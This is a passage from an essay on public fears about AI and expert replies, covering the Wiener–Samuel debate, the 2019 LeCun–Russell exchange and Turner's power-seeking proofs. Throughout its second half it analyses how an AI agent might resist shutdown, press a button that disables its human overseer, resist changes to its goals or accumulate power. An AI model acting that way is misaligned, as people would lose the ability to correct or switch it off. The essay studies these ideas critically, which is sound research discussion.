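The story spread around the world. The Guardian reported in its headline that a chess robot "grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent". The wording is accurate, but it sounds like a description of an assault. "Opponent" is the usual word for the other player in a chess game, but next to a broken finger it also suggests a motive.

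The robot's skill at chess had nothing to do with the injury. A program that chose terrible moves would have been just as dangerous if it controlled the same arm. An arm that works within reach of children should stop when it touches a hand, and should not be able to grip hard enough to break a bone. This one lacked adequate protection for the people near it, as did the robot that killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979.

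### What South Koreans wrote online

Interviews such as those in *Us vs. Them* show that some South Koreans found AlphaGo threatening. Two Korean research teams tried to measure opinion on a larger scale by analysing what people wrote online.

For *A SNS Data-driven Comparative Analysis on Changes of Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Yun, Yang and Lim (2016) collected 1,720 Facebook posts, mainly from public groups and pages about AI. They classified each post as positive, negative or neutral by counting words from a list of 882 positive and 1,679 negative terms.

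| Year | Posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 592 | 29% | 15% |
| 2015 | 643 | 19% | 16% |
| 2016 (to August) | 485 | 16% | 28% |

Negative posts jumped in 2016, the year of the match, and "AlphaGo" was among the 15 most common nouns. Yun and colleagues think the jump probably happened because people had begun to see AI as a possible threat, and they mention warnings by Hawking and Musk. There were also more very positive posts than in earlier years, so some people were becoming more enthusiastic.

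The method makes the jump hard to interpret, though. In 2014 and 2015, many posts were about study groups for people learning about AI. The list of positive words includes the Korean for "free of charge" and "help", so a notice offering a free study group would count as a favourable opinion of AI. By 2016, study groups were no longer among the most common terms, and positive posts could have declined for that reason alone.

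The negative list has a similar problem. It includes "mistake", "failure" and *aksu*, the Korean term for a bad move in Go. A post saying that Lee had played a bad move in the second game could therefore have added to the apparent hostility towards AI. The posts also come from people who had chosen to follow the subject. The yearly totals can't show whether any change in opinion came in March.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence*, found a different pattern in comments on AI news articles from January 2016 to December 2017 at South Korea's largest web portal. They sorted the comments into anger, dislike, fear, happiness, neutrality, sadness and surprise. One of the periods they examined, 7 to 17 March 2016, included the AlphaGo match. Happiness was the most common emotion in most of the events, and anger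 declined over the two years.

This fits poorly with the image of a nation in shock. But emotions in comments are an uncertain guide to beliefs about AI. Lee and colleagues measured reactions to news stories, and a comment celebrating Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game would probably count as happy. A reader can also enjoy an exciting match while believing that AI is dangerous.

### What the polls asked

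Pollsters ask people for their views directly instead of inferring them from the words they use. On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game in Seoul, YouGov (2016) polled 5,018 adults in Britain. It first told them that a Google program had beaten the world champion by four games to one at Go, which it described as the world's most complex board game. It then asked about the future of AI: "are you more excited or afraid of its possibilities?"

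The answers split almost evenly, at 31%, 32% and 37%, so at most 37% of people were more afraid than excited, even just after being reminded of the defeat. The poll can't show whether the match had changed anyone's view, because YouGov told every participant about it and had no earlier answers to the same question. YouGov could have improved the poll by leaving out the sentence about Go for half of the sample.

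The British Science Association survey that Conn reported in the same month may not reflect the result of the match, although the two are sometimes mentioned together. Fast and Horvitz list a survey by the association under 2015 which, according to its title, found that one in three people consider the rise of AI a threat to humanity. If this is the survey in which 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity, people answered it before Lee played.

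The Korean studies also lack a proper before-and-after measure, which would require asking the same people, or two comparable samples, the same question shortly before and shortly after the match. Yun and colleagues compared whole years, and *Us vs. Them* asked interviewees to describe how their own views had changed.

Poll results also depend heavily on which question is asked. In the British Science Association survey, a majority feared for jobs, but far fewer feared that AI would destroy humanity. Journalists could accurately report from the same survey either that most people fear AI or that most people do not expect it to destroy humanity.

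Offering a middle answer also makes a difference. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, 10% were more excited and 38% felt both equally. Comparing these results with the 2016 YouGov poll, in which about a third were afraid, can't show that fear has risen, because the polls covered different countries, "concerned" is milder than "afraid", and Pew asked about daily life, while YouGov asked about the future after first mentioning a champion's defeat.

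A nurse might expect AI to improve diagnosis but worry that it will cost her sister a call-centre job. She could tell YouGov that she is more excited than afraid, tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited, and be among the 60% in the British Science Association survey who feared for jobs. None of these answers would show whether she expects people to lose control of AI. Pew's question doesn't mention control, so the 50% who were more concerned than excited may include people thinking of unemployment, false information or children's homework.

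Low response rates add further uncertainty. In June 2025, the polling company Hankook Research invited 35,245 South Koreans to take a survey about AI, and 1,000 (2.8%) completed it. The survey's stated margin of error, 3.1 percentage points, assumes a random sample. The real error could be larger if people with strong feelings about AI were more willing to answer, and weighting the results by age, sex and region might not correct for that.

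## The expert answer that a machine does only what it is told

Since at least 1960, experts have often answered the fear of rebellion by saying that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Ada Lovelace made the same point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* quotes her as writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

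In May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked this answer in the journal Science. Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Arthur Samuel of IBM defended the answer in the same journal that September. Wiener's main example of a machine escaping its maker's control was Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel.

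### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's program looked ahead and scored positions with a formula, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. It could not check every line of play, because a game of checkers offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to Burck. Samuel therefore added two routines that let the program learn from experience, and he described them in a 1959 technical paper.

The first routine stored positions the program had met, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score instead of the formula. If that search had looked three moves ahead, and the stored score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

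The second routine changed the formula. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, such as how freely a side can move, and the program set their weights by checking the formula against its own search. Suppose the formula scores a position at +6, but the search finds that the best line of play leads only to +2. The program then reduces the weights of the features that raised the score. After many such corrections, the formula better predicts what a deeper search would find. Samuel fixed one weight himself, for being ahead in pieces, so that the program would always play towards a win.

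According to Wiener, programs of this kind could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel did not think this made the machine generally superior to him. He told Burck that it won because of its perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an "unimaginative" analysis that would take a person years.

Samuel may have caught up with his checkers program for a while. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the machine had systematically beaten its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers." Burck wrote that October that it consistently beat Samuel. The two accounts may describe different periods. Either way, both sides of the argument could cite the fact that Samuel had chosen the goal and the features but not the final weights.

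### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People took this to mean that humans could always intervene in what a machine does, and so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener rejected the belief completely, arguing that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

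Wiener's evidence was the checkers program. A program with fixed weights seems rigid to an opponent, who can beat it repeatedly with the same trick, but the trick may stop working if the program adjusts its weights. People who had played against programs that did this told Wiener that the programs showed originality. He concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the person who made them.

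Samuel could stop his program whenever he liked, and it could do nothing except play checkers. He had lost only the ability to predict its moves and the weights it would settle on, and losing that kind of control does no harm in a board game.

Wiener thought machines could do harm outside games because they are fast. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they might need longer than the machine needs to finish, and then their criticism comes too late. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work perfectly. The criticism can come too late even if the machine is no more intelligent than a person, as long as it is quicker at the task.

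He made the same point with a medical comparison. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his legs are. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but lack the information they need to know when to use it. This weakens the reassurance that someone can always pull the plug.

Speed matters most when the machine's goal is wrong. Wiener imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10, and customers buy a million a month, then making a million earns a profit of $40,000 a month. Making three million is three times as good by the measure the owner gave the machine, but it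 costs $180,000 and still brings in only $100,000, so he loses $80,000 a month, or $480,000 in six months.

Wiener's other example was nuclear war. He expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules rewarded destroying enemy bases but deducted nothing for losing one's own cities, the machine could learn a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country it was meant to defend.

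### Obedient genies and clever slaves

The bottle factory and the war machine follow their instructions exactly, so neither is rebelling. The danger comes from people who state a goal badly and then cannot correct it in time.

Wiener used fables to illustrate the same danger. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 in consolation. The magic in these stories carries out commands literally, and Wiener thought machines would too. If we can't interfere with a machine once we have started it, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

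Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an article he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even if people should have asked for something else. The psychologist Steven Pinker equates Wiener's warning with what researchers now call the value-alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match what people want.

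One passage of the 1960 article does not fit this reading well. Wiener wrote that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved in ancient Rome must have controlled their less intelligent masters. He added that as machines come to work at a higher level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

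Wiener's comparison of machines to Greek slaves works better as a point about dependence than as a claim that intelligent machines will form wishes of their own. A slave had wishes before anyone bought him, but a checkers program had none, and Wiener gave no argument that an intelligent machine would develop them. A master who relies on a slave's judgement and cannot check it will end up doing what the slave suggests, whatever the slave wants. An owner who can't follow the reasoning of his planning program is in the same position, even though the program has no wishes.

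Wiener's later remarks support this milder interpretation. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether it was science fiction to talk of thinking robots taking over the earth, he replied that it was, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike.'" He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide, not assassination by the machine, and that machines would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they could.

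The same magazine quoted Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT. He compared the computer to a knife, which is useful for eating but dangerous in irresponsible hands. The comparison covers misuse, but not the case of Wiener's factory owner, who was neither malicious nor especially reckless. He only asked for bottles, but his machine, unlike a knife, could keep working for six months after he stopped directing it.

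### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He adds that, except for an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Freethink's version of the passage includes the words "Wiener to the contrary", so Samuel was asserting a belief that Wiener had rejected.

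Samuel also explained why machines can seem to have intentions. These are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which the machine works out by following the programmer's rules. A checkers program's apparent determination to trap a piece is an example of the second kind. Samuel never told the program to trap that piece on that move, but the trap follows from his instruction to value being ahead in pieces and his rules for searching for good moves.

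Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd, but some of his colleagues came close to accepting the second. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, considered people no more and no less determinate than computers, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. Many philosophers also hold that people can have a genuine will even if physical causes determine everything they do. On either view, following rules does not by itself prove that a machine has no will.

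Samuel's argument is much stronger against the idea that a machine might spontaneously develop a will. Nothing in the checkers program represented Samuel, the computer's power supply or the world outside the board, and neither learning routine could add such a representation. More practice would only give the program better weights for the same features. Anyone who feared that the checkers program, or later Deep Blue, would come to resent its makers could have read the code and found nothing from which resentment could develop.

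He was still making the argument in 1964, when he told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules, change how they modified them, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful machines. But he said they would do none of this until people had shown them how, which would require people to develop a still greater understanding, so humans would necessarily stay on top.

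Samuel admitted one apparent exception. People might build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Burck supported him by estimating that copying all the cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But Burck also put the brain at about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices would cost about $10.5 billion. Cost was therefore a much weaker obstacle than Fortune's readers would have thought, though Samuel's own objection was that people knew too little about the brain.

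Samuel (1981), by then at Stanford, reviewed a 1952 paper of Wiener's for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Wiener had written in it that the danger from machines was the embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings," not "an independent will." Samuel considered that conclusion still valid. He complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation," and thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified."

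Wiener's main warning of 1960 is still consistent with the 1952 sentence that Samuel approved, because a badly chosen production target or a careless rule for winning a war is a human shortcoming that a machine carries out. His disagreement with Samuel was about how serious the danger was and whether people would notice their mistakes in time.

The years up to 1981 are weak evidence on that question. No computer had started a nuclear war, but Wiener had warned about what would happen if governments left that decision to a learning machine, and they had not done so. He said only that disaster was possible and gave no dates or probabilities, so Samuel could fairly object that nothing could prove him wrong.

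### Derived intentions can still do harm

The claim that a machine does only what it is told can mean several things, and Samuel's argument doesn't support all of them. It can mean that everything a program does results from its instructions and input. This is true unless the hardware fails, but it is also true of a program that launches missiles by mistake. The claim can also mean that programmers know what their program will do, but Samuel's own program sometimes surprised him. Or it can mean that a program does what its programmers want, and the bottle factory is a counterexample.

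People find the answer reassuring because they hear the last meaning, but the argument establishes only the first. Samuel's exception for malfunctions makes the two easier to confuse. When software goes wrong, the machine has usually followed an instruction whose effects the programmer did not foresee, rather than malfunctioned. Deep Blue's puzzling 44th move, for example, may have come from a bug that a programmer wrote unintentionally.

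Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" raise a similar problem. If a factory owner tells a program to make as many bottles as possible, it may derive the intention to buy more sand, then to rent more warehouses, and then to borrow money to pay for them. Each step follows from his instruction by rules that programmers gave the machine, as Samuel described, but the owner never mentioned loans and would have forbidden borrowing if he had thought of it. The more actions a program can consider, the harder it is for its owner to think of them all beforehand. This problem hardly arises with a checkers program, because every subsidiary aim it can derive is a position on the board.

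A machine without a will can therefore do serious damage while obeying orders, and researchers have since recorded many real cases of programs that achieved a goal as it was written but not what their designers intended. This damage still isn't rebellion, because the factory program doesn't oppose its owner. He can correct it by stating a better goal, if he finds out in time and the program can't stop him.

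### When nobody writes the rules

Samuel's answer assumes that a programmer has told the machine how to proceed. That was only partly true of his own program, and much less true of later systems.

| System | What people supplied | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's chess formula | The features and their weights | The best move according to the formula |
| Samuel's checkers program | The features, the weight for being ahead in pieces, the learning routines | The other weights |
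| AlphaGo | Human games, the rules of Go, the reward for winning, the training method | How to judge a position and which moves to consider |
| A large language model | A large body of text, the training method, ratings or rewards for its answers | Nearly everything about how it answers a question |

Samuel's claim is still partly true of AlphaGo. Its developers chose the reward, and everything its networks learned through self-play was aimed at winning games of Go. But no programmer wrote a rule that led to move 37, or could have told AlphaGo how to find it by explaining Go. Self-play can also produce faults that nobody intended, such as KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones.

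Samuel might correctly reply that the developers had still shown these programs how to learn, but this undermines his conclusion that people must remain superior to machines. He told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the intelligence it imitates. AlphaGo's developers understood neural networks and training very well, but they did not understand Go better than AlphaGo did, and knowing how to make a program learn doesn't necessarily mean knowing what it has learned.

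In 1964 Samuel thought control and understanding would grow together, because he believed nobody could build a mechanical brain without first understanding thought. Burck's article described the Perceptron, a machine built by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognise letters by automatically strengthening connections that had led to correct answers. Modern neural networks, which are distant relatives of the Perceptron and not copies of the brain, have since made Samuel's view look doubtful. Their developers made them far more capable by improving the training and adding data and computing power, but their understanding of what happens inside the networks has not grown as much. On this point Wiener's expectation that people's understanding would fall behind has been more accurate.

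It is hard even to say whose intentions Samuel's rule would point to in a large language model. The model learns from text by millions of people, who wrote for their own purposes and mostly did not know that a machine would be trained on their words. If the model produces a threat, one can say that its training data contained threats and that nothing came out that had not gone in. But none of its developers meant to put a threat there, and the explanation will offer little reassurance to the person threatened.

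This removes one argument that trained systems have no will, but it doesn't show that they have one. Samuel could say that his program had no wish to survive because he had not written one, and he knew everything he had written. The developers of a language model didn't write its ability to translate or tell jokes, so they can't rule out a wish to survive just because they didn't write one. They have to test the model to find out what it does.

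### IBM's reasons for saying so

IBM, Samuel's employer, had its own reasons to describe computers as harmless. The historian Pamela McCorduck gives the best-known account in her book *Machines Who Think*, and *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes it at length. At a stockholders' meeting, some stockholders asked IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives worried that customers might find the machines so psychologically threatening that they would refuse to buy them.

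According to McCorduck, IBM responded with a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as just a "quick moron", and Lovelace's remark became a sort of slogan. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". In the abstract of his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

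The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field's funding, is more cautious. It records that IBM researchers supported early work on AI, but the company's interest then cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support. Work on checkers and chess continued. The passage doesn't mention frightened customers, and a company might reject a research programme simply because it doubted it would pay.

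The accounts are compatible, since IBM could have had commercial doubts about AI and also worried about its image. But neither proves that fear of customers caused the retreat. The National Academies account states that it drew little on the participants' own records. The Taiwanese article goes further than the passage it quotes, claiming that IBM suspended its AI projects and that Samuel went to Europe to join competitors. Yet in October 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research. IBM also publicised Samuel's game against Robert Nealey in 1962, which it would hardly have done if it had been determined to hide its game programs.

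A commercial motive wouldn't make the answer false. Samuel probably believed it, since he was defending it at Stanford in 1981, when he no longer had IBM's computers to sell. But the motive helps explain why such a short version spread. The phrase "quick moron" was meant to calm customers, but it describes what Wiener feared, a machine that works very fast and has no sense of what its owner really wants.

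Other researchers worried that public hostility would harm their work. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which Feigenbaum and Feldman included in *Computers and Thought* in 1963. Armer disputed several arguments against machine intelligence, but said he was not trying to convert the people who made them, only asking them to tolerate research into the question. He suggested treating intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so that a machine could be far ahead of people in one respect and far behind in another. This was less reassuring than IBM's slogan because it set no limit on how far machines might advance, but it let people admit that Samuel's program played better checkers than Samuel without concluding that it was about to take over.

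## The expert answer that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Samuel's answer was most convincing for programs whose rules people had written. Many experts offer another reassurance that also covers systems that learn from data. They argue that even a very intelligent machine would have no wish for power, because in people that wish comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019.

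### The argument from evolution

Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and leaves the goal open.
2. Animals have the goal of surviving because natural selection favoured those that did. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to assume that the two go together.
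3. AI systems did not go through natural selection and did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. They will therefore try to survive or dominate only if people give them that goal.

Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The elephants are the better evidence, since males and females presumably have similar intelligence but behave very differently. Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

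The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued much the same in his book Enlightenment Now (2018). He wrote that people confuse intelligence with motivation because natural selection, a competitive process, happened to produce both in humans. LeCun repeated the argument on Twitter in 2023, saying that humans would remain the "apex species" even after machines became more intelligent. He expected engineers to design AI systems that resemble a brilliant employee who doesn't try to run the office.

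This is a good answer to anyone who thinks, as Charles Krauthammer did after Deep Blue's win, that a will appears once a mind becomes complex enough. The elephants and orangutans show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to rule. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Natural selection and deliberate design can both produce a drive, and nothing in the argument rules out other sources. A large language model, for instance, learns from text by people who have these drives, and it may imitate those drives even though no engineer intended it to.

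### Overpopulation on Mars

Other experts leave open whether machines could become dangerous and say it is too early to worry. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Whether it is too early depends on how far away the danger is and how long people need to prepare. If dangerous machines are 50 years away and making them safe takes ten, people can wait, but if they are 15 years away and the work takes 20, people are already late. Ng's comparison accounts only for how far away the danger is. The AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in his book Human Compatible (2019) that a closer comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

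### Why a machine might not need an urge

The main reply to Zador and LeCun is that a machine with no urge for power could still seek it because power is useful. This reply is older than their essay. Its best-known example comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety.

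Omohundro chose chess as his example because it seemed harmless. According to *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), his transcript of a conference talk, Ron Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro told them that chess machines could also do harm.

Omohundro argues that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't play chess when it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the argument to the goal itself. If someone tried to make the robot play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains the idea to friends, though people in Omohundro's audiences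 had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's list of these aims includes staying in existence, keeping their present goals, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups many or all of them under power-seeking. According to the paper, the claim matters because, if true, it lets people predict some of what an agent will do without knowing anything about its final goals, as long as the agent takes sensible means to its ends.

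Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun find this reassuring because a machine will then serve whatever goal people set, but Bostrom worries that a brilliant machine might have making paperclips as its only goal and still seek all the resources it could get. They disagree about whether having a goal is enough to make an agent act as if it wished to dominate.

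If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a machine could come much closer to rebellion than any machine in Norbert Wiener's warnings of 1960. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner by following his instructions, but he could have stopped it by switching it off in time. Omohundro's robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off.

### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Elliot Olds, a reader, started it by objecting that power and survival help with almost any goal. He argued that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it could not trade while off.

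Russell then described a very small decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the robot off.

Suppose, for example, that the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 on average, and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot would press it even if the chance were one in a million, although nothing in the problem represents hatred, fear or a love of power.

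The same numbers illustrate LeCun's answer that designers would include safeguards. If the robot receives a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button, pressing is worth only 0.95 and the robot leaves the human alone. This safeguard fails if the chance of shutdown rises to 10%, because leaving the human alone is then worth 0.90. A penalty of 10 would work at any probability, since the coffee is never worth more than 1. But it applies only to the button, so if the robot could also lock the human out of the kitchen, its designers would have to anticipate that too.

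Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell's example. LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

- The robot has no further interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They would also include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly.
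- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The point about delivered coffee is correct for Russell's problem, but it doesn't help before the coffee arrives, or with a goal that has no natural end, such as making money. The adversary program that beat KataGo at Go gives some support to the claim about specialised machines, but it had practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and KataGo did nothing to prevent this. People might not get to practise against a dangerous machine.

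Zador questioned whether attacking the human would really be the best plan. People might retaliate or build protector robots, and an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best solution to the problem as he had specified it. He added that he wanted to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody could ever switch off. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is valid but hardly natural. Russell was right about his own example, but Zador fairly questioned how well it represents the world, where attacking people is risky.

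LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would build one. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and mentioned social media systems that choose posts to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He took this as evidence that people correct their mistakes. Russell said it proved his own point, because Facebook had made the correction only after putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

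LeCun also made a version of Ng's argument about timing, saying that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems beforehand, and the systems then did their task without regard to the objective. He wrote that machines that could devise new strategies to pursue an objective existed "in games and simple simulation", but that nobody had a good design for one that worked in the real world. This part of his case is weaker now, because companies run agents based on language models that plan and carry out long tasks on real computers. It is less clear whether those agents pursue objectives as Russell's robot does.

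Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective, and must change it when bad effects appear. People should also be able to train minor aspects of the objective easily, through simple interaction, as parents teach children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective nobody could modify and was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

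Bengio suggested that the two sides differed in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the machine's values right, but Russell was not when human existence was at stake. Bengio also worried that more powerful agents would be better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and would leave people less time to react.

LeCun's list leaves the question open because it depends on people remaining able to change a machine's objective. He thought a machine's objective would be easier to change than a human's, since engineers can modify a machine directly. According to Omohundro's argument, a capable machine would try to stop them, just as the chess robot would resist learning checkers. The participants never resolved whether a machine could become capable enough to resist before anyone noticed that its objective was wrong.

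### How often staying on is the best choice

Russell's example shows that one particular objective can make a robot resist shutdown, but not how common such objectives are. Because we don't know what an agent values, one way to estimate this is to assign its values at random. Suppose that switching the agent off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties, all four are equally likely to be the best. The probability that the agent must stay on to get its best outcome is therefore 3/4. If staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes, the probability is 99/100.

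The result is the same if we start with fixed values, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, and assign them to the four outcomes in every possible order. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 orders, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. The agent has no special preference for survival in any of these cases. Staying on is usually better because it can lead to three of the four outcomes.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. A process has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

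Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the definition subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

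Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each choice. "Most" therefore means most arrangements, as in the example with 24 orders, and the theorems don't require values to be independent or random. They prove that if one choice offers all the options of another and more, at least as many arrangements favour the first as the second. So for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour avoiding a permanent off state whenever there are several other places to end up.

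They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player runs into a ghost, the game ends in one final state. Staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The proof has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues mention. It covers optimal agents in finite worlds and assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The researchers expected their main conclusions to carry over but had not proved it. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

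Gaining power is not always the best choice, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a state that is extremely good for a few goals can have high power even if another state is better for most goals. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an earlier version of the work, Turner softened his claim that agents tend to seek control over the future and called one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological".

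### Costs, designers and counting sheep

The probability of 3/4 also depends on treating all the outcomes alike. If we draw the values evenly from between 0 and 1 and then change one assumption at a time, it moves a long way:

| Assumption | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| One off outcome, three others, no costs | 75% |
| Resisting shutdown costs 0.2 | 55% |
| Resisting shutdown costs 0.5 | 27% |
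| Designers set the value of shutdown at 0.9 | 27% |
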